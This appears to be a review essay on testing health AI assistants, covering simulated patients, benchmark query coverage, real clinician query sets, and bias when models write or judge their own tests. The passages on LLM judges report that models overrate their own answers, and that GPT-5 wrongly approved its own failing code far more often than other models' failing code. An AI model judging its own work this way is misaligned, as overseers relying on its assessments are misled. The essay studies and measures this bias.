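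There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to current systems. The participants used the models in 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The simulated patient had a short prompt telling it to use plain language and invent nothing, whereas Verily's simulator was designed to hold back details until the assistant asked for them. The participants were also healthy people acting out a written scenario. Someone who is ill might take more care over the answer, but would not have a tidy description of the symptoms to consult.

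### Why a convincing patient can still be unrealistic

Developers often ask people whether a simulated patient seems real. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2025) shows that their answers can be misleading. The researchers had GPT-4o play 44 patients with respiratory problems, using facts from recorded practice interviews between medical students and resident doctors acting as patients. They gave GPT-4o the students' original questions so they could compare its replies with the residents'.

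Two clinical educators reviewed the content, but not the realism, of 21 of the conversations and judged 96.6% of GPT-4o's replies accurate and appropriate. Their most common complaint was invented or misleading information, which they found in 2.8% of exchanges.

In a separate test, 50 psychology students read ten human and ten GPT-4o dialogues and guessed the source of each. They recognised only 42% of the GPT-4o dialogues, worse than guessing. The students tended to answer "human" whatever they read, so the virtual patients were less convincing than this figure suggests. Half of the students had received a hint that computer-generated replies tend to be more formal, avoid words like "um" and are sometimes longer.

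| Students | Called human dialogues human | Called GPT-4o dialogues human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| With the hint | 85% | 48% | 36 points |

A short hint more than tripled the students' ability to tell the two apart. Untrained readers had missed the differences because they did not know what to look for.

The differences were clearer in word counts. Across all 44 conversations, GPT-4o used fewer words than the human patients but a more varied vocabulary. It also used 20% fewer interjections, such as "oh" and "hmm", and 26% fewer pronouns.

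Newer models have not solved the problem. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with ten models and found that all of them used too few interjections and too varied a vocabulary. Human replies averaged 12.9 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close at 13.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. The models also expressed fear, disgust and sadness more often than the human patients, most of whose replies were neutral.

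All ten models' replies were closer in meaning to the clinician's question than the human replies were. Real patients wander off the subject or answer a different question. If every simulated patient answers directly, the test can't show whether the assistant would recognise such a reply and ask again.

The human conversations may not be the right standard for comparison, though, because the "patients" were doctors, who know which facts matter, and they were speaking aloud. Someone typing to a chatbot would not normally write "um", so adding fillers to a written simulation could make it less realistic. The automatic measures also have not been validated against clinicians' judgments. They are useful for finding differences, but a developer still has to decide which ones would affect the system being tested.

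### How VERA-MH changed its simulated users

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe correcting several of these faults. VERA-MH tests whether chatbots respond safely to users who may be suicidal. A language model plays the user, and an LLM judge marks the conversation with a rubric that clinicians developed. Most of the paper's authors work for Spring Health, a mental health company.

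Early versions of the simulated users wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time. They sometimes put their state of mind between asterisks, exchanged long pleasantries and thanked the chatbot profusely. A suicidal user who is articulate, patient and grateful is probably much easier to support than one who gives curt replies such as "whatever".

The developers told the model to match its language and tone to the persona, and to end the conversation if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more useful to offer. Many simulated users then left in apparent frustration. This at least allows a test to reveal a kind of chatbot failure that a polite user would prevent.

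The number of personas rose from 10 to 100. Clinicians set the proportions at 30% each for high, medium and low suicide risk, and 10% for no risk as a control group. Other characteristics, such as age, money worries, isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts, were combined at random. GPT-5.2 wrote biographical details, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each suggested a phrase for the persona to use, and clinicians checked the results. The developers left out race and withheld the personas' names from the simulator because models tend to fall back on stereotypes.

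These changes seem sensible, but it is unclear how realistic the simulated users have become. Belli and colleagues note that the users' messages are shorter than the chatbots' replies, but this is weak evidence of realism. In their published statistics, the average length of a user message is 57 to 66, apparently in words, depending on the chatbot. That is about three times the average for real users in realsim. People in distress may write more than people planning a holiday, so the right comparison would be with real conversations about mental health.

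Clinicians rated the realism of VERA-MH conversations in an earlier study, but Belli and colleagues caution against relying on those ratings. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot. A clinician might therefore rate a simulated user as realistic because it talks like a therapy patient, when it should talk like a chatbot user.

Instead of asking the simulator to be brief, a developer with access to real logs could draw a maximum length for each message from the real distribution and have a program reject any draft that exceeds it. The KMed team did something similar when it sampled the number of messages and the amount of disclosure from real counts. The developer could also use the logs to set the frequency of complaints and abrupt endings, since telling the simulator to be less patient might produce users who give up too often.

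### What the queries are about

Even perfectly realistic messages make a poor test if they cover the wrong subjects. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined the subjects covered by six public tests of health AI. The team, all Apple employees, started with 20,034 queries and removed those that appeared to come from health professionals, which left 18,707. GPT-5.2 labelled most of these, and a program labelled the highly structured queries about data from wearable devices.

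About 59% of the original 20,034 queries were written by people, as search questions or posts to medical forums. The rest are HealthBench conversations, most of them written by a language-model pipeline, and wearable-device queries, which a program expanded from 857 case studies. Using language models to write tests therefore does not fully explain the gaps the team found.

| Subject | Share of test queries | Share of US office visits to physicians |
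|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |

Chronic-care queries are scarce partly because the wearable-device queries all count as general wellness advice. Excluding the wearable-device queries raises the chronic-care share from 5.5% to about 6.7%, which is still low.

Office visits are an imperfect standard. People with diabetes may see a doctor regularly for tests and prescriptions without asking a chatbot about them, and someone with a minor rash may ask a chatbot and never see a doctor. A log of health conversations with chatbots would be a better guide to what people will ask an assistant. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that a good average score on these tests is weak evidence of how well an assistant handles long-term care.

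The team also found few queries that referred to older adults (4.6%) or children (6.4%). These figures are harder to interpret because many people do not state their age. Someone who types "can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril" may well be 75, but the query would not show it.

Suicidal thoughts appeared in 73 queries, or 0.39%. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is lower, at 0.05%, but it covers messages on every subject. The number and type of examples are a more serious problem for a safety test. Of the 73 queries, 62 came from a collection of forum posts, and only 9 came from HealthBench and the wearable-device tests. An assistant could handle all 9 correctly and still have a true failure rate of up to about a third.

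Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health test should come with a query profile, much as a clinical trial reports who took part. The profile has five parts:

- the clinical topics covered
- what users want, such as urgent advice, education or help with a chronic condition
- how much context the queries contain
- how complex and risky the cases are
- how often they include laboratory results, vital signs or scans

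The team has released software that produces the profile. Its labels seem reliable enough for this purpose. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 90% of labels for HealthBench, and two physicians who reviewed 80 queries considered 97% of the labels reasonable.

A profile would also make it easy to compare a synthetic test with its original plan. This comparison would have revealed the excess of cardiology questions in *Fully Open Meditron*.

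But two tests could have the same profile even if one contained patients' hurried messages and the other contained polished paragraphs. The profile also has no field for who or what wrote the queries. Adding their origin, the name of any generator and the distribution of message lengths would take little effort, and would help readers judge whether a model is being tested on queries written by a model from its own family.

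### Using clinicians' real queries

Researchers can instead test systems on real users' queries. Two studies from 2026 did this with clinicians' queries and reached opposite conclusions about whether general models or specialised medical tools give better answers.

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) at first relied on two public tests, including HealthBench. A peer reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that OpenAI had developed both HealthBench and the model that marked the answers, as well as one of the best-performing models. In response, the researchers added 100 queries that clinicians had typed into a secure GPT service at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

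The three general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 4. Two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, averaged 3.24 and 3.17. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the specialised tools.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set, Real-POCQi, built from 620 queries that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians chose between two anonymous answers at a time to queries in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to even, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points.

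| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real queries | A hospital's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real queries | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149 |
| Method | Scoring each answer | Choosing between two answers |
| Rated higher | General models | OpenEvidence |

The choice of platform could explain some of the disagreement. Clinicians learn what a tool does well and take those questions to it, so queries from OpenEvidence's users probably suit OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison on 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence still came first, but its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. The choice of platform may therefore have increased a lead that OpenEvidence would have had anyway, although chance could also explain some of the drop.

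The researchers also accessed the systems in different ways. Vishwanath and colleagues had to query the specialised tools through a web browser but used a programming interface for the general models. The reviewer objected that hidden limits in the browser versions might affect the answers. Feng and colleagues had access to OpenEvidence through a programming interface, which avoided the formatting and truncation problems of its website.

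That access came from OpenEvidence, which had an obvious interest in the result. The company also collected the queries and ran the survey, although it agreed the data collection plan with outside researchers, and an independent statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without accounts, but the general direction of the results was the same.

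Privacy affected what each team could use or publish. Vishwanath and colleagues removed identifying details from their 100 queries but had not released them when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, so outsiders could not check whether the queries were typical or favoured one kind of system. Real-POCQi is public, so anyone can inspect it, but future models may train on it.

The published Real-POCQi queries are edited versions of what physicians typed. The team excluded follow-up questions and anything that might identify a patient, then had Claude Opus 4.6 lightly rewrite the rest. This protects patients but makes the set unsuitable for studying how physicians word their queries. The team also sampled 100 queries from each of 36 specialties and balanced those with and without patient details, so the set's mix of subjects differs from that of the original pool.

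Exchanging the query sets would help explain the conflicting results. If the same physicians compared the same systems on both sets, any remaining difference would have to come from the queries. Vishwanath and colleagues could already use Real-POCQi, but Feng and colleagues would need access to the NYU queries.

Clinicians wrote both sets, so neither is suitable for testing a symptom assistant. The invented hospital could collect its own set by asking patients in a supervised trial for permission to keep 100 messages. Staff would remove identifying details by hand to preserve the patients' wording, and physicians would decide the correct level of urgency for each message.

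A set this small can show that a synthetic test is too easy. Suppose the assistant gets 90% of the synthetic non-emergency queries right but only 82 of 100 real ones. The 95% interval for the real score is about 73% to 88%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The hospital could then read the 18 failures to see whether the patients had been too brief, left out a symptom or asked about something the generator never covered.

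The hospital would still struggle to collect enough emergency messages. If emergencies make up 2% of messages, it would need about 5,000 real messages to find 100 of them. It could instead recruit people to act out emergency scenarios, as the Oxford researchers did, and compare the advice the assistant gives them with the advice it gives simulated patients in the same scenarios.

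## Tests that favour their author: Gemini, GPT and Claude as translators

The peer reviewer who objected to HealthBench suspected that a company's test might favour its own models. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured this effect in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a test, took all three tests and marked all three models' answers to the one it had written. On average, every model came first on its own test. The effect was large in languages that the models write poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara, and much smaller in English and Korean, which are closer to the setting of most clinical tests.

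### Three models and three tests

Each model wrote 200 texts for each language pair. Its instructions set a random topic, length and style for every text, much as the invented hospital's plan sets a symptom and a persona. All three models then translated all the texts, and the model that wrote each text marked every translation of it from 1 to 6. The main results are averages across four directions, from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English.

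Some models give higher marks than others, so Xu and colleagues converted the marks into ranks, with 1 for the best translation of each text.

| Author of the test | Gemini's mean rank | GPT's mean rank | Claude's mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Self-bias compares a model's rank on its own test with its ranks elsewhere:

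self-bias = rank on its own test − mean rank on the other models' tests

For Gemini, this is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2 = −0.261. The result is negative because a lower rank is better. The same calculation gives −0.294 for GPT and −0.550 for Claude. A model that translates well in general would rank well on all three tests, so the subtraction largely cancels out its general ability.

The table also shows how a self-written test can change which model a developer chooses. The fairest way to compare two models is on a test written by the third. By this measure, Gemini beats both GPT and Claude, and GPT beats Claude, but Claude ranks first on its own test. The true order is uncertain, because two of the three gaps in these third-model comparisons are below 0.05.

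The formula treats the other models' rankings as correct, which can make a fair model look biased. Suppose three models are equally good. GPT and Claude always rank themselves first, while Gemini is impartial and gives itself an average rank of 2. On the other two tests, Gemini alternates between second and third, averaging 2.5, so its self-bias is −0.5. If all three models always ranked themselves first, each would have a self-bias of −1.5, although each would rank itself only one place above its fair average. Ratings by people who speak the languages would avoid this problem, but Xu and colleagues leave them to future work.

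### Writing the test and marking it

A model could gain an advantage by writing texts that suit it or by marking its own translations generously. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing by using MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality, to mark the translations. Google developed both MetricX and Gemini, and four of the five authors work there. But any consistent bias in MetricX towards Gemini's translations would affect all three tests and cancel out. The researchers isolated the effect of marking by having the models mark translations of human-written texts.

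| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Marked translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and marked the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

For all three models, the bias from doing both jobs was significantly larger than the bias from writing alone. It was also significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, all except Gemini in Kurdish (+0.005). Xu and colleagues do not report whether the average biases from writing alone differ significantly from zero, and Claude's −0.093 is small enough that much of it could come from the other models' biases.

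The researchers conclude that the two sources of bias compound each other, but the table supports only part of this. Models that wrote the texts were more biased when they also marked the translations. For models that were already marking, writing the texts as well increased the bias only for Claude, while Gemini and GPT were more biased when they marked translations of human-written texts. This second comparison is rough, because the human-written texts may differ from the synthetic ones in other ways. In a cleaner experiment, each model would mark the translations of all three models' texts. This would need no new translations and would show the effect of writing, marking or both on the same material.

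Dividing one row by another is also an unreliable way to calculate how much of the bias comes from writing the test. Marks from 1 to 6 produce many ties, while MetricX gives much finer scores. Without ties, the three ranks on each test would add up to 6, but in the first table they add up to between 4.1 and 4.5. The same preference can therefore produce a different self-bias depending on how the translations are marked.

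### Why a model might do better on its own texts

One explanation Xu and colleagues propose is that a model chooses texts it can translate. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with its text, which may have steered it away from phrases it could not handle. When the models wrote only the Bemba text, translation errors on the MetricX scale rose from 2.73 to 8.49 for Gemini, from 4.76 to 5.33 for GPT, and from 3.89 to 4.07 for Claude.

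This can't be the main cause of the bias. Easier texts help every translator, so they favour the author only if they are especially easy for it. Self-bias also persisted when the models wrote no reference translation. In Bemba, it shrank from −0.59 to −0.52 for Gemini but grew from −0.20 to −0.25 for GPT and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude.

The other explanation is that each model has a recognisable style, which it translates more easily and marks more favourably. To measure style, the researchers compared the character sequences in each text with those in the five most similar texts by the same model and the five most similar by each of the other models. In Bemba, the similarity between texts by the same model averaged 35.8 for Gemini, 37.8 for GPT and 38.6 for Claude. Between models it ranged from 31.6 to 36.4. In English, Gemini's and Claude's texts were almost as similar to another model's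 texts as to texts by the same model.

Of the 400 texts that each model wrote in Bemba and Aymara, 89 of Gemini's and 23 of GPT's got stuck in repetition, but none of Claude's did. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times. Gemini translated the repetition as an ordinary phrase about other activities. This suggests that a model may be good at repairing its own mistakes, but the evidence is thin. The published percentages imply that, of Gemini's 89 repetitive texts, Gemini removed the repetition from 12, GPT from 8 and Claude from 5. Repetition also cannot explain why Claude, which wrote no such texts, had the largest bias when it did both jobs.

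### Choosing more varied texts

If a repetitive style causes the bias, more varied texts should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this by taking three sets from each model's 200 texts: the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and a random 50. The results are averages across Bemba and Aymara.

| Marker | Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
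| MetricX | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| MetricX | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| The author | Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| The author | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The author | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

With MetricX scoring the translations, bias was significantly lower for the most varied texts than for the most similar ones. It was 29% lower for Gemini and 34% lower for GPT, and it disappeared for Claude. Claude's reduction was the largest by the researchers' own figures, although they describe it as more modest than the others.

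Variety helped much less when the model that wrote the texts also marked the translations. Gemini's bias fell by 38% and Claude's by 12%, while GPT's fell by 5%, which was not significant. The random set is the more useful baseline because a developer would normally start with an ordinary set of texts. Against that baseline, variety made a noticeable difference only for Gemini, and it required generating four times as many texts as the test needed. Changing the marker looks much more effective, at least for Claude, whose bias on random texts was −0.616 with its own marking and −0.053 with MetricX.

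### What happened in English and Korean

Self-bias was small when the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, ranging from −0.15 to +0.14. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' more varied English. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias from marking alone, measured on texts that people had written, also shrank to between −0.11 and +0.10. The models may be less able to recognise their own phrasing in Bemba or Aymara. Most clinical tests are in languages that the models write well, such as English, so they may recognise their phrasing more easily when marking those answers.

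Translation between Chinese and English was too easy to be informative. Each model gave itself the highest average mark, but always by less than 0.1 on the six-point scale. GPT's average marks, for example, were 5.987 for itself, 5.986 for Claude and 5.980 for Gemini.

The experiment closest to clinical queries had the models write, answer and mark open-ended questions for a chatbot.

| Language of the questions | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
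|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | +0.005 |
| Korean | +0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's bias in those languages was about as large as in Bemba.

Much of GPT's figure probably comes from ties. GPT ranked 0.205 better on its own English test than on the other two, but Gemini and Claude also ranked better on it, by 0.122 and 0.107. All three could improve only if GPT gave more answers the same mark, so that tied answers shared the better rank. Subtracting the average change on each test corrects for this and leaves a self-bias of −0.06 for both Gemini and GPT and −0.10 for Claude. The same correction to the main translation results leaves −0.26 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT and −0.44 for Claude. All three models therefore seem to have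 a small, similar bias in English, although the researchers report no significance tests for the chatbot results.

Even these questions are not much like a patient's message. The only English example the researchers published is a rhyming riddle about finance in London. It is unclear whether a model would gain more or less from having written a message like "hit my head on the cupboard yesterday".

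The study also covers only three models, all from 2025, which their developers have since replaced. In another experiment, tests written by the three models produced the same ranking of three weaker open models, Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3. None of the models that wrote the tests was being ranked, and the gaps in quality were large. A hospital comparing assistants could likewise generate its queries with a model from a different family than any of the assistants.

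### When language models mark medical answers

Choosing an outside generator does not solve the problem of models marking their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models from four families answer the 620 physician queries in Real-POCQi. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each query without being told which model wrote which. Their measure is the mean rank the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. This is almost the same as self-bias, with the sign reversed.

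On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The figure ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published results imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding names is not an effective safeguard.

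Random errors can look like self-bias here. A judge that makes many of them will tend to place a bad answer near the middle, higher than a more accurate judge would. This may explain some of the bias of the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last. It cannot explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias, because the other judges already placed its answers near the middle. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so it cannot rule out that the other judges underrated some of them.

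A model's preference for its own answers can show up in its rankings but not in its raw marks. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Its marks were probably low because it was strict with every model.

Physician-written rubrics do not remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models mark one another's answers on HealthBench and used a majority vote of five models as the reference. After adjustment for how leniently each judge marked overall, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so not all of the 10.9 points was self-preference. The Llama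 and Claude judges showed no strong preference for their own answers.

Self-preference was greater for criteria that deduct points, and for subjects such as communication and emergency referrals. A judge marking its own answer might therefore be especially likely to overlook advice telling the bus driver to wait and see, which loses points under the invented hospital's rubric.

### Favouring relatives

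A hospital might choose a judge that is a different model from its assistant but belongs to the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with four open model families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge marked its own answers. In comparisons between two answers, judges from the same family as an answer gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. The effect ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

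The study also shows that researchers can easily mistake quality for bias. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen seemed to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points.

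Familiar wording may be part of the cause. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, assigning each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the bias, because good answers may also be easier to predict.

### Judges that did not favour their own family

Some apparent self-preference is poor judgment. If a model gets a question wrong, it may also struggle to recognise the right answer, and so vote for its own wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges voted for the replacements almost as often, so poor judgment accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier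 methods. The rest was uneven. On a broad set of exam questions, for instance, Qwen2.5-72B still voted for its own wrong answers 19 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Most of the judges were older open models.

The remedy depends on why the judge favours an answer. If it is responding only to style, rewording the answers might help. But a judge that has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with apixaban would approve that advice in any wording, and the hospital would need a more knowledgeable judge or a physician.

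Other studies found that the bias depends on the model. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves and their families, two earlier Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which also used human scores as a baseline, found no significant preference in any of three families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern except when the only judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also agreed least with people.

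In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions based on heart and diabetes guidelines, and 14 models answered them with supporting quotations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether the quotations fully supported the claims, including its own, and ranked itself seventh. Two other judges, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3, ranked it seventh and sixth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have shown no preference for its own answers because checking a claim against a quotation leaves less room for taste than ranking whole answers. However, it had also selected which sentences counted as claims, and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that this affected the results.

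Models can favour their own output even when the judging task is narrow. When Pombal and colleagues had models judge whether code would pass specific tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. It made few errors overall, but they strongly favoured its own code. On a test of following instructions, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

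## Whether the advantage appears in code, reasoning and search tests

Outside translation, the evidence conflicts. Models from the generator's family showed no clear advantage on a code test or a set of reading puzzles, after accounting for their ability on other tests. Tests of mathematics, exam knowledge and common sense favoured the models that wrote them. Two analyses of search tests, by largely the same researchers, disagree. Much of the conflict comes from how each study measured the advantage and who supplied the correct answers. The results fit a small advantage from writing the questions, perhaps one to three points out of 100, and a larger one when the generator also supplies the correct answers.

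### Code that either runs or fails

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested code completion, in which a model fills a gap in an unfinished program. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate items from the same prompts. Automatic checks and human reviewers removed 252 of the 2,052 items, which left about 600 from each generator. Nine newer models then attempted the remaining items, and a completion passed only if the finished program satisfied hidden checks.

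The researchers looked for a family advantage with a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a given model passes a given item:

log-odds of passing = model's ability + difficulty of the generator's items + language, task type and length + family advantage

The last term applies only when the model and the generator share a family, as when GPT-5.5 completes an item generated by GPT-4o. The estimated advantage was small and not statistically significant.

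Kumarappan and colleagues do not report the size of the estimated advantage or its uncertainty interval, so readers cannot tell how large an advantage the data rule out. A rough calculation from the numbers of items and models suggests a margin of error of about two points either way, so the study would probably have detected a three-point advantage but not a one-point advantage. The regression also estimates one average for all three model families, so a gain for GPT models could have cancelled out a loss for Claude models.

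The models ranked similarly whichever generator wrote the items, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. This rules out large distortions, but the correlation would still be 0.90 if one of nine models rose three places and the rest kept their order. The top three models scored 43.5%, 43.3% and 40.5%, so an advantage too small to detect could decide which ranks first.

Two features of the study made an advantage less likely. No model took a test it had written, because the generators were older than the models tested. The generators also had less influence over what counted as correct, since each reference solution had to run and pass its own checks. A generator could still misunderstand a task and repeat the mistake in both the solution and the checks, but two people reviewed each item. About a third of their rejections were for oversimplified or "textbook-perfect" code, and rejecting it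 may have removed some of the generators' habits from the test.

### How a weak family can look disadvantaged

Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, used reading puzzles instead of code. A typical puzzle is a short passage with one sentence that contradicts the rest, and the model has to find that sentence. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA-3.3-70B each produced 700 puzzles, and 12 models took all four tests. The researchers calculated a bias index for each test:

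bias index = mean accuracy of the generator's family − mean accuracy of all other families

The published values are −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, +2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for LLaMA. No family's models scored highest on that family's own test. The researchers concluded that the tests did not favour models from the same family as the model that generated them.

The index does not support this conclusion because it does not account for how good each family is in general. For example, family A could be weak overall while its test favours it.

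| Invented scores | Test written by A | Test written by nobody's family |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 56% | 50% |
| Other families | 70% | 70% |

Family A normally trails by 20 points but trails by only 14 on its own test, a relative gain of 6 points. The index for that test is 56 − 70 = −14, which makes the gain look like a large disadvantage. The regression in *DevBench* avoids this error by including an ability term for each model. Family A would get a low ability estimate, and the 6 points would appear as a family advantage of about 0.24 on the log-odds scale.

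The problem also affects the published results. The formula is supposed to cover all 12 models, but applying it to all of them gives +13.9 for GPT and −9.1 for Claude, largely because Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged only 19.5% across the tests. The published values match the formula's results only when it is limited to the seven strongest models. Even among those seven, Claude's +2.00 is not a sign of favouritism, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the same rivals by an average of 3.2 points on the three tests it had not written.

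### Tests built from a model's failures

The generators of these puzzles also had to try to solve them. If a generator solved its own puzzle, it wrote a harder version and tried again, and the puzzle usually became final when the generator failed. Each finished test therefore consisted partly of puzzles its generator had already failed, which would lower that generator's score and could hide an advantage from writing the puzzles.

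Yoa and colleagues also published scores on the first drafts, before this selection, so the two stages can be compared. To correct for ability, each figure below is the author model's lead over the other three on its own test, minus its average lead over them on their tests.

| Author | First drafts (points) | Finished test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.1 | −2.5 |
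| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.3 | −2.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +3.1 | −1.3 |
| Average | +2.1 | −0.6 |

All four models that wrote tests did slightly better than expected on their own first drafts, and GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B each came first among the 12 models. On the finished tests, only GPT-4o kept an advantage, mostly because it did unusually badly on LLaMA's test. The averages are uncertain by about two points for the drafts and three for the finished tests, so the results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a small advantage from writing and a handicap from the selection cancelled out.

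In another experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the puzzles, GPT-4o checked them, and a puzzle became final only when Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to solve it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points lower on this test than its average on the original four tests. The other six models scored an average of 0.6 points lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from first to third among the seven, although Yoa and colleagues reported no systematic change in the ranking.

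Researchers had seen this effect in earlier language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model from four existing tests, and repeated this with 18 models. Scores fell for nearly all models, but most for those built on the model used as the filter. On one test where most models had scored 80–90%, filtering with the strongest model left none above 45%, and the models' ranking depended on which model was used as the filter. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that such filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filtering model has already mastered them.

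Suppose the invented hospital has three assistants, A, B and C, that each answer 80% of 1,000 queries correctly and make their mistakes independently. To get a harder test, the hospital keeps only the 360 queries that A or B got wrong. If the assistants give the same answers again, A and B each score 44% and C still scores 80%. In practice the gap would be smaller, because some queries are difficult for every assistant.

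*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical test, MedMistake, built in this way. Language models played patients and doctors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for the doctors' mistakes and turned each one into a single patient message intended to provoke the same error. The test includes the 3,390 of the 7,010 messages for which either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake.

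| Model | Used to select questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No | 53% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20% |

Proniakin and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score. It also makes progress between versions hard to judge. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 12 points, but some of that gap probably exists because, of the two, only the older model's failures determined the questions. GPT-5's failures also determined the questions, yet it came second of the 12 models tested, so it might have done even better on an unselected test.

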